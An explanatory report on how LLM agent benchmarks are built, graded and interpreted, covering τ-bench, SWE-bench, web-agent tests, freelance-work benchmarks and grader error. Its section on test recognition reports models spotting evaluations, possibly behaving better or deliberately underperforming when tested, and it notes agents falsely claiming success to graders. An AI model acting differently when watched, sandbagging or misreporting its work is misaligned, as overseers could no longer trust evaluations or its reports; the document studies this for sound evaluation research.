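# Evaluating LLM agents: when higher benchmark scores mean better agents, and when they do not

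## What an agent benchmark score is made of

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a place to carry them out, that researchers and companies use to test AI agents. An agent here means a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, such as GPT or Claude) together with software that lets it do things such as run commands, edit files, click through a website or query a database. A program or a person checks the agent's work, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks that passed.

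People use these percentages to choose which model to deploy, decide whether a change to a system helped, and measure how far the field has come (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*). Older tests of language models mostly graded answers to questions. Attention moved to agents as the best models approached full marks on many question sets (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*).

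Six benchmarks recur in this literature:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 GitHub issues (reported bugs and requests) from popular Python projects, which human reviewers screened; the agent edits the code, and the project's tests decide whether the edit works.
- SWE-bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, introduced as a harder successor, has 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories, 731 of them public, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files.
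- τ-bench, from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, puts the agent behind a customer-service desk, with 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and a second language model in the role of the customer.
- OSWorld gives the agent a whole desktop operating system to work with, and scripts afterwards inspect the files, settings and databases it leaves behind.
- Terminal-Bench sets command-line jobs, each with its own container (a sealed-off computing environment), tests, and a solution that a person has verified.
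- ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how many moves the agent needs compared with people.

### One run from start to finish

A retail task from τ-bench makes a good specimen, because Yao and colleagues print nearly all of it.

The evaluation software first loads the task, which consists of a shop database with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and a short script for a simulated customer named Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both figures. The script adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief in conversation. The agent never sees the script, so it has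 to find out what she wants by talking to her.

Next the harness, which is the software around the model, builds the context, the text that the model will read. The harness also provides tools, handles errors and determines when to stop. Here the context starts with the shop's policy document and descriptions of fifteen tools, seven of which can alter the database.

After Mei's opening message, the model either replies to her or makes a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a function and its arguments. A sensible first call looks up her customer number from her name and postcode, and another fetches her order. The harness recognises each call, runs the function and adds the result to the context. These lookups don't change the shop's database. The model then calls the return function with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card, which changes the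 order's status to "return requested". This call has changed the environment, which is made up of the things the agent acts on (the database and the simulated customer).

In the notation of Bjarnason and colleagues, at each step *k* of the loop the model receives a context C*ₖ* and generates a response G*ₖ*, and the environment sends back a result R*ₖ*. The record of a run, or trajectory, is the chain C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂ and so on until the last step. In the harnesses they studied, everything stays in the text that the model reads next, so a small early difference can make two runs of the same agent turn out quite differently. In τ-bench, a run stops when the simulated customer produces a stop marker or after 30 agent actions.

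The grader is the code, model or person that gives the verdict. In this task, Mei can't have both the return and the exchange, because the shop's policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The return is worth 54.04 to her and the exchange 41.64. The grader compares the final database with the single correct one, in which the bottle's return is the only change, and searches the agent's messages for those two numbers. If both checks succeed, the run scores 1; otherwise it scores 0. The number of lookups and the agent's politeness don't affect the score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by filing the return without asking Mei to confirm it.

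The retail score is the average of these ones and zeros over 115 tasks, and it measures the model and the harness together. Guo and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and they give the harness six jobs: it selects what the model observes, manages the context as it grows, runs the loop, turns the model's output into actions, stores the state of the work, and checks for errors. Separate software, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the evaluation harness, loads the tasks and collects the verdicts.

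Every run also has a budget. The token budget, a measure of the computation allowed, is the amount of text a model may read and produce in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Benchmarks often cap something easier to count. Deng and colleagues allowed 50 turns, the ARC Prize Foundation stops a game level at five times the human number of moves, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task. Token use can still vary widely under these caps. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

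### Grading an agent and grading an answer

Marking an agent's work is harder than marking a multiple-choice question, which has one correct answer. An agent leaves behind a patch, a spreadsheet or a changed database, and many different patches may be correct. The agent's own report of its work is also weak evidence. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

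A verdict on an agent depends on two properties of the benchmark, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls task validity and outcome validity. A task has task validity if an agent can solve it exactly when it has the ability under test. A grader has outcome validity if its verdict shows whether the agent did the task. Outcome validity is nearly automatic for multiple-choice questions, but agent benchmarks can lack either kind. An agent may be able to solve a task without the ability under test, or be unable to solve it despite having that ability, and a grader may pass a failed attempt or reject a successful one.

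Some of the τ-bench airline tasks are deliberately impossible. The customer asks for a ticket change that the rules forbid, and the right response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks without reading the rules, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. This is a failure of task validity, because an agent could pass without the ability the tasks were meant to test. Outcome validity fails when a code patch passes the project's tests without fixing the bug because the tests missed a case, so the benchmark records a false pass.

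Graders also produce false fails, where a solved task is graded as failed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and used it to get the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen. The grader marked it wrong. Problems with task validity can also count against the agent. An audit of Terminal-Bench found a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests check only one location.

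### Sampling error

Suppose the tasks and the grader are both perfect. Chance remains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that could have been in it. The quantity of interest is the success rate on the whole pool, and all anyone has is the rate *p* on *n* tasks. When each task scores 0 or 1, the standard error, which is the typical distance between those two rates, is

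√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of an 80% score on 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. For a 50% score on 50 tasks, the size of τ-bench's airline half, it is about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so it runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5% in the first case and from 36% to 64% in the second. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

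This figure reflects chance in both which tasks are in the benchmark and how the agent behaves on a given run. Running every task again averages out only the variation between runs. In an example of Miller's, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Running every task twice instead of once then cuts the variance (the standard error squared) by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

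Bjarnason and colleagues isolated the variation between runs by testing each of their agents ten times on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B, in a harness called R2E-Gym, averaged 23.9%, with runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The formula gives 1.9 points for an agent at that level, so on a rough calculation about half of the variance came from the run and the rest from the choice of tasks. Across all their configurations, the gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that this range applies to SWE-bench Verified and similar tasks, and that anyone using another benchmark should measure the spread there.

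The formula also understates the error, because it assumes that the tasks are independent. The original SWE-bench, from which the Verified set comes, took its issues from only 12 repositories, and an agent that can't get one project's tests to run may fail a whole batch of tasks. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The 1.8 points above are therefore best read as a minimum.

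A comparison of two systems is more precise when both attempted the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both, so subtracting one system's result from the other's, task by task, cancels much of the luck in which tasks were chosen. Suppose system A solves 400 of 500 tasks and system B solves 390. Someone who has only the two percentages must combine two separate errors, and gets a standard error of about 2.6 points on a gap of 2. If the task-by-task results show that the systems disagree on just 60 tasks, of which A solves 35 and B solves 25, the standard error of the gap falls to about 1.5 points. Miller rightly calls this reduction "free", but it requires the results for each task. A's lead is still only 1.3 standard errors, so it could still be due to chance.

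Gaps of that size are common in published comparisons. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

### Three questions put to one number

People use the same benchmark score to judge which model is better, which finished product is better, and whether the field has advanced. Each question needs a different experiment.

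To compare models, evaluators have to hold everything else constant. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare this to a wind tunnel, which isolates the wing without trying to reproduce real flight. Deng and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Pro, running every model in the same harness, SWE-agent, with the same prompt.

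Someone choosing a product wants the opposite. A company that buys a coding agent gets the vendor's harness with it, and a test that took the harness away would measure something nobody sells. The results page of Terminal-Bench 3.0 suits this purpose, since it lists pairs: GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex at 34.4%, Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code at 33.8%. It can't settle which model is better, because the harness changes along with the model. (With 74 tasks, a gap of 0.6 points settles nothing about the products either.)

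Measuring progress over time requires a benchmark that stays the same. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 33.8% on version 3.0 because the tasks were harder. The maintainers now number their versions so that any change to the tasks or to the agent's computing resources means running the agents again. Even on identical tasks, a record that rises from year to year reflects newer harnesses and larger budgets as well as newer models. It may be a fair measure of the field's progress if "the field" includes all three, but it doesn't measure the progress of models alone.

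### What can make a score rise

When a score on an unchanged set of tasks goes up, there are six candidate explanations, and more than one may be at work.

- The model improved. It has more of the ability under test, and the gain should appear with other harnesses and on new tasks.
- The harness improved. Someone rewrote the instructions, added a tool or made the software more forgiving. Zhu, Sun and colleagues give the case of a tool call with a stray comma, which a strict harness rejects and a lenient one repairs.
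- The budget grew, in tokens, time, steps or attempts.
- The system became more closely fitted to the benchmark. Benchmark coupling means that a score depends on someone having trained, tuned or built the system around that benchmark's tasks, tools or grader. It includes contamination, where a model met the problems or their solutions in training. The ARC Prize Foundation suspected something of the kind in its older puzzles when Gemini 3 Deep Think used their number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had never mentioned it.
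- The grader was wrong, or changed. An agent may have found a way to pass without doing the task, or the maintainers may have repaired a test that used to reject good work.
- Chance. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

All six can also lower a score or hide a real gain. A better model may perform poorly in a harness tuned for its predecessor, or run out of time on work it could have finished. After the maintainers of Terminal-Bench raised the time limit to eight hours, the strongest models rarely hit it. Most of the remaining errors were refusals or responses that exceeded the output length limit, and neither shows that the model was incapable of the task.

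## Choosing tasks that resemble the work

The task about Mei Davis's water bottle is tidy. The shop has one policy document, fifteen working tools and a database with no errors. Most paid work is messier, and whoever designs an evaluation has to choose how much of that messiness to keep. The designer can set different parts of realism separately. For example, a task can come from a real client but have its instructions cleaned up, or it can be invented but come with a folder full of irrelevant files.

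Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three benchmarks of professional work that set these parts differently.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | mostly research and writing, 44 occupations | banking, consulting, corporate law | mostly design, video, audio and 3D work |
| Origin | experts wrote the tasks | experts wrote them and made them harder for models | freelancers' past projects |
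| Material supplied | only what the task needs | far more than it needs | only what the task needs |
| Contact with other people | none | none | none |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The subjects also differ in the bottom row, and models were weaker at images, sound and video than at text, so the row doesn't measure how much realism alone lowers scores.

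### Six parts of realism

Where a task comes from limits the kinds of difficulty it can contain. A language model wrote most of the tasks in WebVoyager, a popular test of agents on live websites, from a set of older ones. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested how hard these tasks were with a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 tasks, so about half of the sample hardly tested whether an agent can navigate a website.

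Benchmarks built from real projects also have a selection problem. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 job categories on the freelance platform Upwork. They excluded work that needs physical labour, work whose results take time to appear, and work that graders can't easily inspect in a browser, such as back-end programming. The remaining work covers 23 categories and leans towards visual projects. An agent that is good at code and poor at video will therefore score lower on this benchmark than it would across all remote work.

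A task with complete instructions can't test whether an agent notices missing information, or whether it then asks or guesses. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets one brief with attachments and submits its files without ever hearing from the client. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues went back to the freelancers when material was missing, so an agent may well get a fuller brief than the freelancer did. Deleting a fact from the brief makes the task more realistic only if the agent can still find that fact elsewhere, in a file or from a simulated colleague. Otherwise, if the grader accepts only one answer, the task is invalid, like the Terminal-Bench script with the unstated location.

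Clutter in a workspace tests whether an agent can pick out what matters. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much harder a task becomes when the agent has to find the relevant material itself. Its agents answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 35% of the questions correctly with a good search tool, and 93% when the researchers gave it the relevant documents. An evaluation that attaches exactly the right files tests only the easier version of the task.

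APEX-Agents makes its clutter on purpose, with duplicate files, abandoned drafts and other clients' documents. Brand and Burnham admit that they can't tell how closely this resembles a real office. They also point out that freelancers really do receive small, clean packages, so tidiness distorts the Remote Labor Index less than it distorts GDPval. (ShellBench, the subject of Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, combines clutter with short requests, and the best models complete about six tasks in ten.)

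None of the three benchmarks requires the agent to deal with another person. They therefore leave out customer service and tutoring entirely, as well as the feedback on a first draft that most commissioned work involves. τ-bench fills part of this gap with simulated customers, but chance affects its scores more because the customer may phrase things differently on each run.

An agent that makes a mistake on a benchmark usually loses only the point. In a demonstration by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, an agent searching the web for China's richest person in April 2025 confidently gave the wrong name. On another question, it reported that it couldn't find the information. Both answers scored zero, although a client would much rather have the second. If mistakes carry no further penalty, the evaluation can't distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one with the same number of correct answers. Evaluators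 can't let an agent place thousands of real orders, but they can make some actions in the test environment irreversible and penalize wrong ones.

Short tasks don't require an agent to keep many details consistent. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports that 14.8% of the failures in the benchmark's first round involved inconsistency, such as a house whose design changed from one 3D view to the next. But length is a poor measure of difficulty, since agents do no worse on the benchmark's projects that took people longer. They finish some digital art in minutes that takes people hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

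### Live websites and stored copies

The more an environment resembles the real web, the harder it is to run the same test twice. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions about obscure facts. Agents answer them by searching the live internet, as they do when people use them for research. But pages change, sites block automated visitors and search engines reorder their results, so two runs a month apart take place in different environments.

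Zhu, Sun and colleagues show that an agent can fail a web-search task because the web has changed since the question was written. They ran one agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three web-search tasks from another benchmark, once on the live web and once on pages saved when each question was written. The prompts, tools and step limit were the same. The agent got all three right from the saved pages and all three wrong on the live web.

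The agent failed the question about the richest person because live search returned an outdated summary of a Wikipedia page. Another task required the name of a British school's headmaster. The school's website now blocked every request from the agent, and the agent used up its 20 steps without giving an answer. It had searched for the correct name but found no page to confirm it.

The third case is less clear because the question was ambiguous before any page changed. The agent had to find the mayor of a fighter's hometown, and the saved pages led to Rochester, New York, while live search led to Endicott. Three hand-picked cases also can't show how often drift matters.

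Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks from 2023, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution.

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to try to stop the drift. They had OpenAI's o3 look for pages that support each BrowseComp answer, saved those pages, and added misleading ones that turn up in similar searches. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking whether the saved pages led to the answers. Of the 1,266 questions, 830 remained.

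The counts don't support the conclusion Zhu, Sun and colleagues draw from this, that a substantial portion of the original answers had drifted or become inaccessible. For 124 questions, o3 failed to supply usable evidence. Another 137 were dropped because at least one page wouldn't download, in some cases because o3 had invented the address. The remaining 175 failed the students' check or had other faults. Some needed distances from Google Maps, for instance, and a few had more than one right answer. Dead pages probably account for some of the losses, but Chen and colleagues didn't count them separately.

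The frozen collection lets researchers change one thing at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, an old keyword search method, and 70.1% with a search tool that matches documents by meaning. On the live web, an unannounced improvement to the search engine could produce a similar gain that would look like progress in the model.

A stored copy also has drawbacks. It is tiny next to the web, and every answer is known to be in it. Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 9.8 million documents and found that the open model Qwen3-32B, with the better search tool, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They concluded that the ranking of systems held up, but they had tried only two models, both weak. *CORE* (2026) moves the questions onto 553 million web documents that other people collected for a different purpose.

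Stored copies also go out of date. A copy preserves the facts as they stood on one day, so it can't test whether an agent finds today's price or notices that a policy has changed. Old tasks on the live web can become too easy. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a date that has passed. One calls for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent can now look up what happened.

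The stored copy is better for comparing two models, or one agent before and after a change. A company that wants to release a web agent to customers can't avoid some live runs. It should do those runs for all the candidates within the same few days, and include an old agent left unchanged since the last round. If the old agent's score falls, the web has probably changed.

### Web agents on live sites

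In early 2025, several developers reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues doubted that web agents were that good, so they tested them on a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Many of the tasks are human-written ones from the original Mind2Web, which the researchers checked and sometimes rewrote. They also wrote 75 new tasks. They graded difficulty by the number of steps a person needs: up to 5 for easy tasks, 6 to 10 for medium ones, and at least 11 for hard ones.

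The study tested six agents. Each run started on the relevant website, and the agent was told not to use Google. At least two people judged every run from its screenshots and actions, and a third person settled disagreements.

OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, including 83% of the easy ones, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28% and 31%, and the best of them was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The crude search-only agent solved 22% of a sample from the new benchmark, compared with half of its WebVoyager sample.

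Much of the fall from 90% therefore reflects easier tasks in the older test, and some of it comes from WebVoyager's automatic grader, which often accepted an agent's false claim of success. The ban on Google isolates the skill of navigating a site, but it may make the new figures understate how useful these agents were, since a real user wouldn't mind if the agent used Google.

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since changed a lot. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 42.3% as the best result among its 22 evaluations, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. That is lower than Operator's earlier score, although GPT-5 is a newer model and ran in a different harness. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4. This is the company's own figure, and the test had changed slightly since 2025 because the maintainers of Online-Mind2Web replace tasks that stop working. Even so, a few replaced tasks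 can't explain a rise of about 30 points over Operator's score. Web agents now appear to handle most errands of this size on popular websites, but this is weak evidence that they can handle longer jobs that involve several programs.

### Paid freelance work

Of the three professional benchmarks, the Remote Labor Index is the closest to work that somebody paid for. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work for $41 on average, and kept 240 projects. These projects originally cost a median of $200 and took a median of 11.5 hours, though a few very large jobs raise the averages to $633 and 29 hours. One project requires animations of a pair of earbuds, and another requires interior designs based on an apartment's floor plans.

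The agent receives the brief and the input files. Human graders then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At launch in October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 accepted jobs to 38. (The slightly higher figure of 16.1% in The Decoder dates from when only 218 of Fable 5's projects had a grade.)

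The setup changed along with the models in those months. The first agents had $30 and one hour per project, and few of the right programs. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent also criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. Longer time limits and better software don't explain the whole increase, since Opus 4.5 already had improved versions of both and scored only about 4%. Separating the causes would require running the 2025 models in the 2026 setup, and nobody has published such a run.

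The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is cleaner because both ran in the same harness. Fable 5 leads by 7.5 points, with a standard error of about 3 assuming the two results are independent. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but Fable 5's larger allowance may have contributed to it.

A rate of 15.8% means that agents can do about one in six of these self-contained commissions without talking to the client, not that they can do 15.8% of remote work. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such benchmarks to track how useful agents are as assistants, but they think even a very high score wouldn't show that an agent can take over a whole job.

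### METR's messiness ratings

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the messiness that most benchmarks leave out. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated METR's software and research tasks on 16 properties of real work, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, mistakes that can be irreversible, a need to coordinate with others in real time, and a need to seek out information that the instructions omit. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has.

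Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But when the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group, success rates rose at a similar pace over time in both. Clean tasks therefore overstated how much agents could do, but did not clearly overstate how fast they were improving.

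It is unclear how far this finding applies to real jobs. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even their "messy" group was fairly tidy. The finding also covers only models released up to early 2025. Because the researchers did not vary messiness experimentally, messy tasks may be harder for other reasons.

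### When a model recognises the test

Models can also recognize a tidy task as a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The score was the probability of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. Both did better on agent transcripts than on ordinary chats.

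This shows that models can spot a test when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or that they then act differently. Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour by suppressing patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent, according to the model's system card (2025).

An evaluation is useful only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. When the test measures ability, such as fixing a bug, it may not matter much whether the agent recognises the test, because the job is the same either way. Results are weaker evidence when the test measures care or honesty, because an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in use. It could also hold back and score below its ability. More realistic tasks can help here too, by removing possible clues such as fake company names, spotless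 folders and unusually complete instructions. A direct check is to mix test transcripts with records of real use, remove the obvious labels, and see whether the model can tell which are which.

### One office task in two versions

Suppose a maker of medical equipment wants an agent to prepare price quotes, and a clinic has asked for 40 infusion pumps.

In the clean version, the agent gets the clinic's email, the current price list and full instructions. Each pump costs $1,150, orders of more than 25 get 5% off, and the agent must put its answer in a spreadsheet. The grader checks for a total of $43,700. This version is easy to build and repeat, and it tests whether the agent can apply a pricing rule and produce a usable file.

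The realistic version has the same correct total. The request is a single line from a sales manager, and the shared folder holds last year's price list, an unfinished draft of next year's, and quotes for other clinics. The discount rule isn't in the folder, but a simulated colleague knows it and will answer if the agent asks. The agent can't take the quote back after sending it. A total of $41,040 shows that the agent used last year's price of $1,080, and $46,000 shows that it never found out about the discount.

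One such pair proves little, so the company builds 40 and runs the same agent on both versions of each. Suppose the agent passes 34 clean tasks and 22 realistic ones, with 14 passed only in the clean version and 2 only in the realistic one. The pass rate drops by 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9. The agent can evidently do the calculations, but something about the working conditions makes it fail. If it had failed both versions, the company would have had to check basic skill first. The 2 tasks it passed only in the realistic version are also worth checking, since luck or a fault in the clean task may explain them.

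The company can't tell from the drop alone whether the old price lists or the missing discount rule caused more failures. To find out, it can run the clean version with only the extra files added, and separately with only the discount rule removed. If the extra files cause most of the failures, tidying the shared folder may help more than buying a better model.

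## Grading by execution and checking the grader

The company with the price quotes has its tasks, but it still needs a program to tell good quotes from bad ones. Opening the agent's spreadsheet and looking for $43,700 is a simple example of execution-based evaluation, which means running what the agent made, or inspecting what it left behind, instead of comparing its text with a reference answer. Most agent benchmarks grade this way because it is inexpensive and repeatable, and because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work. But these graders also make mistakes, often enough to distort comparisons between agents.

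### Hidden tests

SWE-bench takes its tests from each project's history. Every task began as a pull request, a proposed code change, that the maintainers accepted and that added or altered tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code and passed after the change, should show that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after, should show that nothing else broke.

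The agent gets the issue and the old code but never sees the tests. When it finishes, the grader applies its patch, puts the pull request's test files in place and runs both sets. A single failure in either set fails the task. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the pass-to-pass tests come only from the files that the pull request's tests touched. A patch can therefore break a distant part of the project without failing.

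The weakness of this method is that developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give the example of a date-entry form in the web framework Django, which crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The only change requested in the issue was that the form stop crashing. The hidden test requires the form to return exactly the string "0-0-0", because the original developer's fix happened to return that. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the form already did for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the task.

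### Comparing the final database

In the Mei Davis task, τ-bench compared the final database with a reference and searched the agent's messages for two sums of money. An annotator creates the reference by writing down the changes that a correct agent would make. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), the grader computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each table that an agent can alter, and each hash must match the one from the reference.

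This method works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the customer's script doesn't say which card should get the refund, two good agents may refund different cards, and the grader will fail one of them. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, inspected the tasks with low success rates, and rewrote scripts that allowed more than one outcome. τ-bench can also check individual actions and messages, but *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that the main reward for most tasks excludes these checks.

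Hidden tests check only some of a patch's behaviour, so they can miss faults in the rest. A database comparison, by contrast, checks every row but accepts only one final state, so it can reject a good outcome that the annotator didn't think of.

### What wrong verdicts do to a score

Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the false-pass rate (the share of failed tasks that the grader passes) and *b* the false-fail rate (the share of solved tasks that it fails). The score comes from solved tasks that the grader passed and failed tasks that it passed by mistake:

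observed rate = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose a grader fails 10% of correct solutions and passes 10% of incorrect ones. An agent that solves 50 of 100 tasks gets 45 passes from those and 5 from the other 50, so the errors cancel and it scores 50%. A better agent that solves 70 gets 63 passes from those and 3 from the other 30, so it scores 66%. The true gain is 20 points, but the measured gain is 16.

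Now the maintainers repair every test that rejected good work, so *b* falls to zero, and they run the better agent again. It still solves 70 tasks, but its score is now 70 + 3, or 73%. Compared with last month's 66%, this looks like a gain of 7 points, although the agent hasn't changed.

If the grader's error rates are constant, the score can't fall below *a* or rise above 1 − *b*, and every true gain is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. More tasks or more runs reduce sampling error but not the grader's error. Someone who knows both error rates can calculate the true success rate, *p* = (observed rate − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

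In practice, the error rates are rarely constant. One bad test may reject nearly every correct patch for its task, while the tests for another task work perfectly. Two agents can also differ in how often they trigger a given fault, so the errors can change their ranking as well as their scores.

Even when *a* stays the same, the share of passes that are false depends on how many tasks the agent solves. In the example with 70 solved tasks, 3 of the 66 passes are false, or about 5%. With the same grader, an agent that solves only 10 tasks gets 18 passes, and 9 of them are false.

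### Tests that reject good patches

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

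The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for functions missing from the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue asks for diagrams that show the types a programmer has declared. The original fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct patch without a function called `get_annotation` fails with an import error before any test of the diagrams runs.

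The tests for one task from the mathematics library SymPy check for more than the task description asks. The original pull request fixed three separate problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the description covers only one of them. Because the tests cover all three, models in OpenAI's runs often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

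Agents have passed some of the 82 flawed tasks. Failing all of them would cap a score at 418 out of 500, or about 84%, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in its *System Card* (2026) that April, averaged 93.9% over five trials, according to the overview page *SWE-bench*. One commenter in the forum thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had thought the benchmark clearly topped out well below 100%, and hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible.

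Even if the model passed all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones. This could be because the auditors were too harsh on some tasks. A strong model may also guess the unstated detail, perhaps by following the conventions of the surrounding code, or it may have memorized the original fix from its training data. OpenAI suspected memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

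A score above 84% therefore means that some passes came from tasks where fixing the described bug wasn't enough, though it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Lower scores can include such passes too, since a model at 80% may be passing some flawed tasks and failing sound ones. A rise from 84% to 94% is weak evidence that a model has become better at fixing bugs from a description.

Eight months before the audit, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had published a much lower estimate by Brand and Denain, who put the share of flawed tasks at 5 to 10%. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid, a rate of 35%. Applied to all 85, that rate implies that about 6% of the benchmark is flawed. They reached 10% by assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the five had solved.

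OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap between OpenAI's rate and Epoch's. Epoch's 14 of 40 gives a 95% interval of about 20% to 50%, which excludes OpenAI's 59%. If anything, Epoch's sample should have contained more flawed tasks, since no leading agent had solved any of them. The most likely explanation is that six engineers per task, backed by a second team, caught faults that two readers missed, so OpenAI's figure deserves more weight.

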